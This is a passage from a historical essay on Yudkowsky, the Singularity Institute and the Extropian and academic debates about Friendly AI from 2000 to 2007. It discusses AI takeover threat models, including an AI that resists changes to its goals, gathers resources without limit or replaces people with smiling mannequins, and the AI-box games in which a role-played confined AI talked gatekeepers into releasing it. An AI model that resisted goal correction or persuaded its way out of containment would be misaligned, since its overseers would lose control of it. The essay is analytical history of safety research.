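He went further with "causal validity semantics", under which the AI examines the causes of its own goals and design. Valid causes include a programmer's considered judgement about what is friendly, while extraneous ones include a typing error or radiation that flips a bit of memory. If the AI finds that it has a goal because of an extraneous cause, it should treat the goal as a fault. Wireheading also counts as extraneous, because the change comes from a quirk in the goal system and not from anything the AI has learned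 about Friendliness.

This part of the design was meant to handle mistakes too fundamental for an ordinary correction to fix. Yudkowsky thought it would let the AI recover even if the programmers had been wrong to build it without selfishness, or wrong about how goals should derive their value. The AI could consider what the programmers had been trying to do, see that the design failed to do it, and choose a better design.

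This method works well for a bit flipped by radiation, since the programmers, the AI and almost everyone else would agree that radiation damage is a bad reason to adopt a goal. Prejudice is much harder to handle, because the programmers would probably regard their own upbringing as a valid source of their moral views and their opponents' upbringing as a source of bias. The AI needs some standard for deciding which of these causes are valid, and its first standard would have to come from the same programmers.

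Yudkowsky knew that the AI might discover something that undermined nearly everything its makers had told it. This "philosophical crisis", as he called it, could happen if the AI found an objective morality or caught the programmers in a deliberate lie. An honest mistake on one subject need not cast doubt on their other statements, but people who lie about something basic will probably also lie about the methods that would expose the lie. The AI might then have to reject almost everything it had learned and every line of its own source code.

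He hoped that causal validity semantics, the "wisdom tournament" or the AI's own intelligence would get it through such a crisis. The wisdom tournament is an exercise in which the AI works out what would have happened if it had met a serious problem while its design was still too primitive to handle it.

### A takeoff that nobody planned

All this assumes that the AI has had time to learn from its programmers. Yudkowsky also worried about a program that began to improve itself, perhaps unexpectedly, while it was still "infant-like". Under his cautious assumptions, a system could begin improving itself before it had general intelligence. He admitted that if it was stupid enough at the start, perhaps no programming or training would survive the self-improvement.

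Programmers could still help the AI by explaining each built-in rule in ordinary English, with a note reading "In case of Singularity, break glass". The young AI would not understand the explanation, but a superintelligence could learn from it what the rule was for. Yudkowsky called such measures "Singularity-safing". He also hoped for a "controlled ascent", in which an AI that found itself improving very quickly would hold back until its Friendliness caught up. But unless the AI already wanted to be friendly, it would have no reason to wait or to follow the spirit of the note.

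The *SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* applied this concern to the rest of the field. According to the *Timeline*, the Institute published them for AI researchers on 14 June 2001, the day before version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI*. The *Guidelines* gave recommendations for developing Friendly AI, and *Creating Friendly AI*, the longer document, explained the reasoning. The recommendations included design features that might soon become necessary for what Yudkowsky called "forward compatibility". Developers whose programs could not yet make dangerous plans would adopt a suitable goal structure early, so that it would already be in place if the programs became much more capable.

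Yudkowsky admitted that a carefully derived goal structure would do more for a system's future safety than for its present intelligence, but he thought it was worth a little extra complexity. He also claimed that a well-designed AI with such goals would never be more than 1% slower than one without them, though he had no working system to measure. A commercial developer would lose almost nothing by following his guidelines if this was right, but otherwise Vinge's old objection that competition favours the less restricted machine would apply.

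### Haste and self-repair

Friendly AI added to the work the Institute had to do before it could safely finish, but Yudkowsky did not conclude that the world should slow down. The revised Principles still urged people to create a superintelligence before a nanotechnological war could break out. In the contents of *Creating Friendly AI*, he put a plus sign next to "selective support" and minus signs next to regulation and relinquishment (deliberately abandoning a technology).

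Fear of nanotechnology was still a reason to hurry, but the daily death toll had become a much weaker one. Yudkowsky now thought a mistake in the structure of an AI's goals could be fatal, so taking more time could save lives even if more people died in the meantime.

He could continue to favour speed partly because he was counting on an architecture that could recover from programmers' errors, which he regarded as nearly certain. The better it did this, the less competent the programmers had to be. He thought that even somebody with no theory of ethics, answering the AI's questions on gut instinct, might end up with the same Friendly AI as an expert. He also thought a perfect Friendly AI would do the friendly thing even if every programmer was wrong about what that was. If someone later wrote a better document called "Creating Friendlier AI", it would redesign itself to match.

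Yudkowsky had once believed that an AI would find the right goals through intelligence alone. He now thought it needed the right starting structure, after which it could do most of the remaining work itself. This left the programmers less to get right, but an AI can repair an error only if the parts it uses to recognise errors are sound. Under his cautious assumptions, the programmers would have one chance to build those parts.

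## 2000–2003: how transhumanists and AI researchers received the Institute

Members of the Extropians list were already arguing in September 2000 about whether anyone should take that one chance, and whether the new Singularity Institute was the right group to take it. Their messages record the Institute's reception among other transhumanists in detail, but only a few people wrote them. The archive index *Extropians By Subject* lists 1,633 messages for August 2000, mostly on topics such as gene therapy, copyright, genetically modified crops and gun laws. In September's thread "Why would AI want to be friendly?", Eugene Leitl, Samantha Atkins and J. R. Molloy did much of the arguing with Yudkowsky. Readers who agreed with him, or who thought the Institute wasn't worth an argument, had little reason to post. The archive therefore shows which objections people raised and how Yudkowsky answered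 them, but it is a poor guide to how many people shared each view.

### Research, belief or engineering

On 3 September, amid jokes on the Extropy Institute's list about what Singularitarians should call themselves, the artist Natasha Vita-More asked a serious question: did the Singularity Institute mean to study the coming growth of machine intelligence and find ways to deal with it, or to "exercise a belief system"? She wrote that people from many technical, mathematical and design fields worked on superintelligence, and she worried that a belief system would narrow what could become an enormous field of study.

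Yudkowsky answered within an hour and a half: "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence." He wrote that the purpose of rational debate is to choose a course of action, not to impress people by pretending to be uncertain. He claimed that the Institute had refined its analysis until it knew its course was significantly more promising than any other. Brian Atkins added that John Smart, who ran a website called Singularity Watch, was handling the other work, including conferences, research about the Singularity and spreading the idea.

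Smart's own text, which Molloy reposted that night, is much less exclusive. Smart put the Singularity 10 to 140 years away, depending on which expert one believed, and invited people who doubted it would happen or were unhappy about it. He wanted them to follow events, educate each other and perhaps invest accordingly. He himself had little doubt that it would happen, because he believed that universal laws of information growth were driving the world towards it.

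Yudkowsky was right that people often have to act before they are certain, and a plan to build something isn't a religion just because its supporters are enthusiastic. Still, he gave Vita-More no way to check the analysis behind his confidence, and nobody had yet tested the theory he was relying on. Creeds also appealed to others in the wider scene. In October, Elaine Walker urged the list to return to an older version of the Extropian Principles, which she found easy to remember and "to chant". Yudkowsky asked for her opinion of his Singularitarian Principles, then reread them and noted that they needed revision. That counts somewhat in his favour, since believers do not usually say their scripture needs revising.

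Leitl had a harsher complaint. On 24 September Yudkowsky had written that people who understood his work shared a "pattern". He said that Mitchell Porter had it, and had been right where Yudkowsky was wrong on a major issue at least twice, but that Molloy did not have it. He compared the situation to an alchemist interrupting an argument between three fourteenth-century physicists with a theory about five mystical elements. He could recall only one person who had suddenly grasped the pattern after a long and bitter argument.

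Leitl replied with a line of "blah" in varying capitalization. He complained that critics who raised technical points got remarks about their mental abilities in return. He told Yudkowsky to "Show us the money" by going away for a few months or a year and coming back with something solid enough to make venture capitalists write large cheques. He said he was leaving the thread but posted in it again the next day.

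The comparison with physicists has some basis, because experts do share background that outsiders lack. But an alchemist could eventually watch the physicists' experiments work, and the Institute had no experiments to show. Leitl's demand was a fair test of whether Yudkowsky could build anything, but not of whether a superintelligence would be safe, since investors could be delighted with a program that later turned out to be dangerous.

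### How many people had to agree

Samantha Atkins was more sympathetic than Leitl, and wrote that the idea both strongly attracted and repelled her. She told Yudkowsky that anyone leading the greatest project in human history had to learn to motivate people, if only so that enough of them understood the project to keep him from "getting lynched or shut down".

Yudkowsky no longer thought of building a seed AI as such a large project. He expected it to cost less than a typical major corporation had spent on the year-2000 bug. He thought it needed only a "rather small number" of people, most of whom would almost certainly "Get It on the first try". If he were a cynic, he added, he might say that talking to anyone else only made it more likely that somebody would shut the project down. He thought the Foresight Institute had tried to be nice to everyone and had then lost out to the government's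 nanotechnology programme.

Samantha Atkins called this part of Yudkowsky's thinking "dangerously immature". She did not believe even he had understood the idea on the first try, or that it was finished. Yudkowsky answered that his purpose was to design the seed, that "Other people can persuade", and that he would stay in the basement if charisma got in the way. Atkins accepted this as fair, provided somebody did the explaining. In another message that day, she wrote that the Institute first had to convince enough people that its diagnosis was right and its design fundamentally sound.

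Yudkowsky may have been right about how many helpers he needed, but a project that recruits mainly people who agree at once will miss some of the people most likely to find a mistake in its basic assumptions. The number of builders also doesn't determine how many other people should have a say, since the result would affect everyone.

Gordon Worley, a supporter, took a similar approach to outsiders in *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*. He wrote that Singularitarians wanted to find people who could help, for example by programming the seed AI, rather than spread their ideas to everyone. He advised a reader who asked why anyone should trust Singularitarians to read their ideas and judge whether they were valid. He asked frightened readers to "show restraint and refrain from trying to block our efforts" and to work on safer versions of the technologies instead. If that succeeded, he wrote, they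 could go on living without the Singularity while others transcended. People could rely on this generous offer only if the AI turned out to be friendly.

### Too dangerous to attempt

Molloy was the most hopeful person in the thread. He wanted scientists to build millions of AIs at once, each about as intelligent as a dog. Some would run factories and markets, and others would supervise those AIs as police, psychologists or executioners. Only the best supervisors would reproduce. Molloy thought that thousands of responsible scientists doing this were the best protection against one mad scientist. He would trust a superintelligence far more than any candidate then running for political office.

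Leitl, who wrote from a university address in Munich, thought this was a recipe for extinction. He had several arguments:

- Among a billion AIs, the chance that all of them would start to improve themselves explosively in the same minute was negligible. The others could therefore not keep the first one in check.
- A thousand apparently responsible scientists would include at least ten lunatics, and the rest would make mistakes.
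- Dogs rarely kill anyone, but this case was different. He asked Molloy to imagine that when a single dog bites a single person, everybody in the world dies.
- A mind that ran a million times faster than a human would live through almost three thousand years in one day.

He thought the machines would wipe out all biological life "as a side effect of them going about their business", not out of hatred. He worried less about nuclear war, because some people would survive it.

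Molloy also hoped that people could keep AIs happy and that the AIs would love them for it. Leitl replied that "You can't reciprocate to a god in any meaningful way", and asked why a god should see people as anything but part of the landscape. Samantha Atkins answered that people are also conscious and intelligent, and that they would be the AI's creators, but to both points she heard a voice reply, "Go tell it to the chimps." She was left hoping that great intelligence naturally leads to compassion between species, though nobody had worked out why it should. Leitl thought the gap between AIs and people would be larger than the one between people and viruses, which scientists study without considering ethics. He also questioned whether an AI would feel gratitude to its creators, asking Atkins whether she felt any attachment to cyanobacteria.

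Yudkowsky largely shared Leitl's view of what an AI would do if nobody designed its goals carefully. When Jon Reeves asked why a superintelligence would bother to exterminate billions of people, Yudkowsky answered that it would have no motive to. The danger, he said, was that it would see no particular difference between people and other matter and would use them for spare parts. Reeves suggested that an AI would value diversity, as most thinking beings do. Yudkowsky asked how that goal would get into an arbitrary piece of source code. He wrote that a goal of being friendly to humans could get in because "the programming team put it there."

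This answers the people who expected friendliness to appear by itself, but not Leitl, who doubted that it would last. He nevertheless said he had no trouble with Yudkowsky's project so long as it did not copy biology or use evolutionary algorithms, which produce programs by random variation and selection. Since Yudkowsky had promised never to use them, Leitl was "sleeping quite safely". But Leitl expected researchers to breed the first real AI by evolution, so he may have felt safe simply because he thought Yudkowsky's method would not work.

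### Whether evolution would undo a friendly design

Leitl thought that the first AI to improve itself explosively would eliminate its rivals and then split into many different kinds, much as early life did. On 27 September Yudkowsky asked why it would split. He argued that diversifying would not help an AI be friendly, survive, be happy or maximise anything in the outside world, and would make sense only for an AI with an explicit drive to reproduce and diversify at the expense of its own welfare.

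Leitl answered on 2 October that no such drive was necessary, because anything that copies itself imperfectly while resources are limited is already subject to natural selection. He argued that the Sysop in Yudkowsky's most extreme scenario could either stay in one place, with limited influence, or send copies of itself elsewhere and so create a population. Friendliness would then last only if every copy resisted change, respected the territory of the others and defeated any evolved competitor, whether from outside or within. Leitl considered these "lots of complex assumptions".

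Leitl was right that evolution needs no intention, so Yudkowsky's question about goals missed his point. But Leitl's argument depends on how imperfect the copying is. If each copy had a one-in-a-million chance of an unnoticed change in its goals, the chance that a million copies would all keep the original goals would be about 37%. If careful checking reduced the error rate to one in a trillion, that chance would rise to 99.9999%. An AI that wanted to stay friendly would have a strong reason to check that its copies shared its goals, which bacteria don't do. A changed copy would also have to gain resources before the others stopped it. Neither man estimated an error rate. Checking the copies also would not help if the first AI already contained a mistake.

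### Distant machines and better people

Samantha Atkins preferred to start with human volunteers, adding hardware and software first outside the body and later inside it, so that humans would remain part of the process and the result would probably care about humanity. Leitl objected that this was slow, that it probably required nanotechnology, that brain surgery was risky, and that neurons and digital circuits work on very different principles. He thought that in 20 or 30 years molecular circuits would be powerful enough for somebody to breed an AI from scratch, while enhancement would have made scarcely any progress, leaving the "cyborg wannabees" as far behind as everyone else.

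She replied that enhancement was already happening gradually as people carried more devices, and that many expected office workers to be online almost continuously by 2009. She thought AI was at least as demanding, since it might need another decade or two of hardware development, significant advances in theory and much deeper thought about the consequences. She also doubted that people were yet intelligent or cooperative enough to build an AI. If they were not, enhancement would have to come first, whatever anyone preferred.

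The next day Leitl admitted that he knew no way to make sure AIs stayed friendly. He thought the only approach that might work was to avoid building AIs with evolutionary methods until uploading was mature, bring as many people as possible through the transition, and then lift the restriction. He did not think the world could give up a technology permanently, but he wrote that speeding up some technologies while holding back others "might save our ass in the end". This is consistent with his reply to Samantha Atkins, because enhancement is too slow only if nobody slows AI down. Yudkowsky's Plan had already rejected this route on the grounds that uploading was forty years away and a nanotechnological war was closer than that.

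Max More also preferred enhancement, though his reason had little to do with dates. In July 1999, he had written on the Extropy Institute's list that he had no interest in being superseded by something better: "I want to *become* something better." This is the Extropian ideal of self-transformation, and being replaced by a machine would not fulfill it, even if the machine were a great success.

More took the dangers of AI seriously. On 6 November 2000 Brian Atkins told the list that the Institute had found a competing AI project, due for completion by 2003, with a greater than zero chance of "waking up". He wished that AI had an organisation like Foresight. In *AI safeguards*, More (2000) replied that he had already planned a discussion for an Extropy Institute retreat early the next year, titled "Machine intelligence: Threat or opportunity?" It would cover whether safeguards were feasible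 and how to make a runaway AI less likely by bringing humans and their technology together. The competing project did not "wake up" by 2003. The Institute's leaders had misjudged how close other people's machines were, and they had no better evidence about their own.

Worley reported that Singularitarians expected the Singularity at some time between the present and about 2030, with the earliest predictions putting a very fast takeoff between 2005 and 2010. He wrote that most of them agreed that if it had not happened by 2030, a disaster had probably prevented it. He did not mention the possibility that AI was harder than they thought.

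### Endorsements and publicity

When the Institute released *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, Yudkowsky printed two endorsements above the preface. Ben Goertzel, then chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind, called it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". Eric Drexler wrote that the Institute had begun to close one of the largest gaps in what people knew about the future.

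This audience respected both men, and Goertzel was trying to build a thinking machine himself. But authors choose which endorsements to print, and neither man wrote that the design would work. Drexler praised the work for addressing a neglected problem, and he chose the cautious word "begun".

The Foresight Institute's news site carried an announcement that the Singularity Institute had gained tax-exempt status, along with a reminder to attend a Singularity interest group at that weekend's Foresight Gathering. Yudkowsky was a senior associate of Foresight and had supplied the text himself, so the item is better evidence of his access than of Foresight's approval. The same site reported a talk by Ray Kurzweil on merging with machines, where a graduate student called his message the most hideous "in human history" and much of the audience giggled.

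Among the Institute's supporters, Worley was unusually frank about the risk. He thought a superintelligence created immediately would very likely be unfriendly, stupid or evil. It might obey an order to love its creator by turning the universe into copies of him. Worley still saw no reason to wait, because he thought research that brought the Singularity closer would also make it safer. That is true of research on Friendliness, but research that only makes AI more capable brings the Singularity closer without reducing the danger.

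### Hibbard's alternative

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, made the most systematic criticism. He agreed that superintelligent machines were coming and could be dangerous, and had his own proposal for making them safe. *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, his annotated list of his writings, dates his first publication on the subject to February 2001.

His proposal used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries to act so as to receive more of some reward. He explained its parts in messages of May 2003 to the Institute's SL4 list and a list for AI researchers:

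1. Experts on human behaviour train a program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language.
2. The AI receives a reward when this program detects happiness. It has no other initial value.
3. The AI builds a model of the world to work out which of its actions led to happiness much later.
4. As it learns, it connects the simple reward to a richer understanding of what makes people happy in the long run.

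Hibbard compared the last step to the way a baby at first values its mother for warmth, milk, smiles and sounds, and gradually comes to value her in much more complicated ways. He also liked that the AI's values could change as human values did, since it would always follow what actually made people happy.

In the same month, Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) raised four objections to the Institute's approach. He argued that it ignored politics and that it left words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" undefined. He also objected that its definition of Friendliness required the AI to separate what all humans share from what varies between individuals. He thought only a superintelligence could do that, and until it became one, the AI would be learning from values its programmers had chosen without any rigorous standard. Finally, he thought Bayesian reasoning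 was an insufficient basis for intelligence, because reasoning has to grow out of learning and the senses.

Yudkowsky replied the next day and largely conceded the point about definitions, calling *Creating Friendly AI* "confessedly incomplete". He said a finished theory would have to describe everything in terms of things that physically exist, information the AI receives and computations it knows how to perform. He found it alarming that he did not have such a theory. He added that a young AI should not be acting in the real world at all, and that if it had to, it might as well do what its programmer told it.

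He made no concession about Bayesian reasoning. He considered reinforcement learning a consequence of it, and a non-Bayesian form of reasoning seemed to him as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. Hibbard answered that he had never asked for non-Bayesian reasoning, though he found the examples of it in the systems of Goertzel and another AI researcher, Pei Wang, interesting. He objected that the Institute's theory of safety included things that belong in any theory of intelligence, such as the claim that any sufficiently intelligent mind will model the events that created it.

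### A law for superintelligence

Hibbard expected the most powerful AIs to run on $5 billion computers owned by corporations and governments, not on researchers' $5,000 machines. He thought corporations would build their AIs to seek profit, and governments would build theirs to seek political and military power. He therefore wanted a public movement strong enough to make governments regulate AI, as they regulate cars and household chemicals.

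Yudkowsky told him, "There is nothing to fight over." He argued that anyone who could give an AI chosen values could just as well give it values that fairly represented humanity, and he found it hard to believe that a person with such deep understanding would choose something "small and mean". People without that understanding would fail to control the AI and kill everyone, including themselves. He knew of no rules that would make a project safe if its researchers didn't already understand enough to write those rules themselves.

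This works if the knowledge needed to control an AI also makes the AI's owners generous. Hibbard had good historical reasons to doubt that, since many skilled people have worked for selfish ones. But the regulators he wanted would need the technical knowledge that Yudkowsky said nobody had.

On 26 May Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific, enforceable regulation that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity, and said that no previous advocate had been able to do so. Three days later Hibbard drafted a regulation requiring any machine that learned and could perform at least N operations per second to have human happiness as its only initial value. He guessed that N might be 10¹⁵ and allowed exemptions for harmless uses.

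In Hibbard's stricter version, only a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project could build such machines. Powerful chips would detect when they were joined into large clusters and stop working unless the owner had an inspection certificate. Police would recruit informers among AI designers, and international inspectors would enforce treaties like those on weapons. The milder version would also license private projects and place inspectors in their design teams. Hibbard listed ways it could fail, such as somebody reaching human-level intelligence with only 10¹¹ operations per second, or Saddam Hussein buying a million PlayStations and hiring some geniuses.

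The draft met the demand for something specific, so Yudkowsky attacked the goal it would enforce. In a message that Hibbard quoted, he argued that either a drug or "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" could satisfy a machine that valued signs of happiness. The AI would seem to behave well until it was strong enough to replace people with mannequins. Even one quintillion would be about 160 million mannequins for every person then alive. If the recognition program scored a mannequin's smile like a person's and the AI added up the scores, the mannequins' total would be far higher than humanity's.

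Hibbard replied that an intelligent mind would understand that human happiness involves family life, friends, food, freedom and meaningful work. He wrote that one of his own simple values was the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, yet he had never considered replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. But understanding what makes people happy is different from wanting it. Hibbard cared about his wife as well as the sound, and he had not shown that a machine that began by valuing the sound would come to care in the same way.

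He argued more convincingly that Yudkowsky could make the same objection to any value defined by what a machine can observe. The Institute avoided the problem by leaving its key terms undefined, which let every designer interpret them as he liked. Each man had found a serious flaw in the other's proposal that the other could not fix.

Hibbard criticized the Institute's politics more harshly, accusing its supporters of "contempt for the democratic process" and comparing them to Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s. Yudkowsky wrote that "There is no divine right of democracy" and that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and said that everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the Institute. In 2007 he recommended essays by James Hughes on democratic transhumanism and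 on regulating apocalyptic technologies.

Goertzel thought much of the quarrel was about how fast AI would advance. In a passage that Hibbard quoted, he distinguished people who expected one brilliant design to improve itself very quickly from people who expected true AI to arrive gradually, leaving time for regulation and peer review. Goertzel himself expected a "semi-hard takeoff" and did not find it reassuring. Hibbard agreed that speed was important, and thought the first intelligent machines could be decades away and the Singularity years or decades after that.

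Because of those dates, Hibbard thought regulation would be counterproductive at that stage of research, so in practice he would have left the Institute alone in 2003. He also answered the argument that regulation might let somebody destroy the world with nanotechnology first. He accepted that it might slightly raise this risk, but he considered unsafe AI almost certain without regulation. Both this view and Yudkowsky's estimates of the opposite danger were judgements.

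Hibbard continued the argument in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005). He considered the Institute's next theory an improvement because it no longer relied on the undefined words, but complained that it still neglected politics. Hibbard (2006) protested that Yudkowsky had illustrated the flaw in Hibbard's 2001 proposal with failed US Army experiments on neural networks, a method Hibbard had never suggested. In September 2012 Hibbard published a note, "The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column", and that December he became a research associate of the Institute.

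### Bostrom brings the subject to academic readers

In *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, a reply to five commentators in the journal *Futures*, Nick Bostrom restated a cautious version of the case. He argued that there is a substantial probability that machines will outsmart humans within 50 years, that the consequences would be immense, and that people should therefore give the possibility serious attention. Readers could accept this argument without accepting Yudkowsky's dates or designs. Ellen Jenkins, one of the commentators, accepted the conclusion but disputed other parts.

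Bostrom went further in "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (2003), which cited *Creating Friendly AI*. He argued that a superintelligence could have almost any goal, even making as many paperclips as possible, and that it would resist attempts to change that goal. He concluded that its makers should give it a friendly highest goal from the start, and it would then have no wish to become unfriendly. He had defended this position against Yudkowsky in 1999. He agreed with the Institute about timing. Since a superintelligence could protect people from nanotechnological weapons, he thought the overall risk would probably be lowest if people built one with great care and as soon as possible.

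## 2002–2007: from building quickly to preventing catastrophe

While Bostrom was recommending both care and speed, Yudkowsky was losing confidence in building AI quickly. By his own account, he realised in about late 2002 that the AI he had designed in the 1990s would have killed everyone, and that he did not yet know how to build a safe one. He described this in two essays from September 2008, *My Naturalistic Awakening* and *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, which the website Read the Sequences reproduces. He admitted that he was unsure of the order of events, or even the year.

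### Intelligence as a way of steering

On 7 April 2002 Yudkowsky announced a draft of "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" on the SL4 list, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It was a chapter for a book edited by Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin that wasn't published until 2007. The chapter described several levels of organisation in human thinking and did not propose different ones for an AI. A reader, Emil Gilliam, asked whether Yudkowsky was keeping too close to the human model. Yudkowsky called the alternative a "Completely Alien Mind Design" and answered that people probably couldn't build one, because they wouldn't understand it while building it. He later regarded this as an excuse, writing that someone who doesn't understand flight supposes that a flying machine needs feathers.

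In the chapter he had contrasted human intelligence, which looks ahead, with natural selection, which is blind and has to try everything out in reality. A third example came from a science-fiction story he was trying to write. The story centered on a physical effect, neither alive nor intelligent, that forced a particular outcome. If C had to happen, then B, which leads to C, had to happen first, and A before that. He then saw that each of the three "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". He called anything that does this an optimization process.

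The word "goal" had misled him, he thought, because it makes people imagine someone who wants something. One can argue with such a person about whether the goal is wise, or expect them to realise that they have misunderstood their instructions. Nobody would argue with the device in the story. Yudkowsky now pictured an AI in the same way. Information comes in through its senses, a model predicts what each action would lead to, and a utility function gives every possible outcome a number. The AI takes the action a for which the sum over all outcomes o,

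Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

is highest. Greater intelligence improves the predictions P. It does nothing to the numbers U, so a more capable AI simply becomes better at reaching whatever those numbers favour.

Bostrom had made much the same point in 1999 with RatioBot, and Yudkowsky had objected that people don't work like that. He still thought so in 2008, when he agreed with a reader that humans do not maximise a utility function. The formula shows that a very intelligent mind could pursue a worthless aim for ever, which refutes Yudkowsky's old belief that intelligence leads to the right goals. It does not show whether the AIs that people build will resemble the formula.

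He then concluded that his interim goal system would have turned everything within its reach into generic tools, "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use". Computing power and energy help with almost any goal, so an AI still searching for the right one would collect them. If it could not learn that goal from any fact about the universe, it would go on collecting them indefinitely.

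Yudkowsky had warned the Extropians of a similar danger in September 2000. But he recalled that in 2001 he had still treated Friendly AI as a precaution, because he didn't know whether a superintelligence that turned everything into paperclips was possible. Now he was sure that one was possible, and that his own design had been an example.

Yudkowsky also did not expect people to keep such a machine locked up. In March and July 2002 he played a confined AI in two conversations, first with Nathan Russell and then with David McFadzean as the human gatekeeper, and both let him out. Two volunteers are a very small sample, but Yudkowsky succeeded at ordinary human speed, whereas Vinge's argument about the prisoner had assumed a mind that thought a million times faster than its jailers.

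### Deciding to stop

Yudkowsky had added Friendliness to his plans in 2000 and 2001 without slowing down. He wrote in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that one reason was pride. People in the field respected researchers who had code, or who needed only money to start writing it, and lost respect for anyone who said "I'm not ready to write code". Another reason was that he had never felt that failure could really happen. He had accepted that nanotechnology might kill everyone, but he assumed that if humanity survived long enough to build a superintelligence, it would be too intelligent to go wrong.

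Yudkowsky decided that he had to stop. He had justified haste partly by comparing himself with rivals who cared less about safety, but he realised that he was "not being graded on a curve" and that even the best available project could kill everyone. He compared the situation to walking over ground that might contain a landmine, where having many clever arguments for taking the next step has no effect on the mine.

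Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, explained why a nearly correct design could still be disastrous. He imagined human values as a sum of 245 parts and supposed that programmers had copied ten of them into an AI. The AI would then act with total disregard for the other 235. The same problem arises if they copy 244 and omit only freedom, for example. An AI with limited resources would have no reason to use any of them on freedom, and it would sacrifice all freedom for the slightest gain in the other values. The omission may do less harm if the values overlap, since an AI designed to ensure that people have friends and interesting work must leave them some freedom. But nobody had a list of the parts, so programmers could not tell which omissions would be harmless.

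Little of what Yudkowsky wrote at the time survives, and it fits the essays only roughly. In a message of 9 December 2002, which a reader quoted under the essay in 2008, he said he wanted to see organisations working on human intelligence enhancement. They would need at least $100 million a year and a way round the legal problems. He wrote that humanity was not paying enough attention for that, and that "Moore's Law goes on ticking". He evidently still chose AI partly because he thought time was short. On 30 April 2003 he told SL4 that the Institute needed an executive director and bright programmers, and that he was planning a book on rationality to attract talent. A month later he admitted to Hibbard that he had no finished theory of Friendliness, which is much closer to "I don't know how to do this yet".

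LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* dates the final realisation to 2003, not late 2002. The difference hardly matters if the change took several months, as the messages suggest. They also suggest that he gave up his readiness to start building before he gave up his sense of urgency.

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, argued in the LessWrong comments on Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) that stopping was itself dangerous. He expected solving Friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AI. A group that insisted on solving it first would probably lose the race, and its work would then have no effect. If somebody was going to switch on a superintelligence, he preferred one that would "only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would.

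The same inequality applies to Legg's case, except that the danger during the wait is careless rivals instead of nanotechnology. If there is only a 20% chance that no rival finishes first, and the careful AI would then have an 80% chance of turning out well, waiting has a 16% chance of success, and a hurried AI with the same chance is just as good.

Yudkowsky replied that Friendliness was the problem of building an AI with large parts of the range of solutions ruled out, not a module to attach to one. He had already found basic faults in other people's plans that looked like "automatic killers". In effect, he thought a hurried AI had almost no chance of turning out well, so there was no benefit in building one first. Another commenter, writing as Yvain, suggested working on safety until the last moment at which one could still beat the competition. That is sensible if one knows how far the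 competition has got, but the Institute's leaders did not know this in 2000, when they worried about a rival AI due by 2003.

### Bostrom's case for safety over speed

Bostrom reached a similar priority without relying on any view of how AI works. *Astronomical Waste* (2003), published in *Utilitas*, begins with what looks like the strongest possible argument for haste. With very advanced technology, an enormous number of people could live happy lives around other stars. Every year of delay prevents some of those lives, and on plausible assumptions this loss far exceeds the 150,000 deaths a day that had moved Yudkowsky.

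But a delay loses only the earliest of those lives, while extinction would lose them all. Bostrom therefore concluded that a utilitarian, who judges actions by the total welfare they produce, should try above all to make technological development safe. He estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

A simple model gives a figure of this size. Suppose that the good future would last T years from now if it began at once, and that each year of it has equal value. Let s be the chance of reaching it. A delay of D years that raises this chance by one percentage point is worthwhile if

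(s + 0.01) × (T − D) > s × T,

which means that D must be less than 0.01 × T / (s + 0.01). If T is a billion years and s is 50%, this limit is about 19.6 million years. Even if success was already 99% certain, it would be ten million.

The result depends on three premises that people dispute:

- **Future lives count fully.** Someone who cares only about people already alive has to weigh the improvement against deaths during the wait. At the death rate of 2000, a rise from 50% to 51% would justify a delay of about two years.
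- **The future is vast.** If people never manage to settle other stars, or if civilisation would last only 10,000 years anyway, the same improvement justifies a delay of just under 200 years.
- **People can change the risk.** If extra work does not make success any more likely, even a day's delay is a loss. Yudkowsky had believed this in 1998.

Bostrom's conclusion would therefore still hold if the future were much smaller than he supposed, whereas the moral premise makes a difference of millions of years. In his 2007 post *Astronomical Waste*, the blogger Peter nevertheless read the paper as showing that most reasonable ethical systems, unless completely selfish or very parochial, should direct charity mainly towards preventing extinction. He also thought readers who had not considered the Fermi paradox might wrongly assume that most of the universe was already occupied.

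The ten-million-year figure is not advice to wait, because the model assumes that nothing else can destroy humanity during the delay. Bostrom feared nanotechnological weapons, and so counted an early superintelligence as part of safety. His argument was that speed had little value of its own. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, later writers usually use the phrase in his title to mean the loss from failing to expand into space, whereas Bostrom meant the loss from expanding late.

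### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky wrote *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* in May 2004 and first called it "Collective Volition". He predicted that an unexpected insight would make the paper obsolete by late June, then added that this had taken two days. In it he listed three requirements for a Friendly AI:

1. The AI must keep a well-specified aim while it rewrites itself. He considered this relatively straightforward in theory.
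2. Its makers must choose something good for it to do. He thought this was harder.
3. They must find a form of aim that does not automatically wipe out humanity. This was the hardest part. An AI that learns to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiling faces.

Almost all of the paper is about choosing something good. Yudkowsky compared arguing about this to planning the victory party before the battle, and said he wrote the paper only because he had a duty to explain what he would do if he solved the rest. To discourage idle speculation, he charged SL4 members $10 to argue about the results for 48 hours, or $1,000 to argue about them until the Singularity.

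His proposal starts from the difference between a decision and what he called a volition. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is A and his volition is B. To work out people's volitions, the AI would estimate what they would want if four things were different:

- **They knew more.** Fred would ask for box B.
- **They thought faster.** Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would see a simpler way.
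- **They were more the people they wished they were.** Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing and would be horrified once his hatred had faded.
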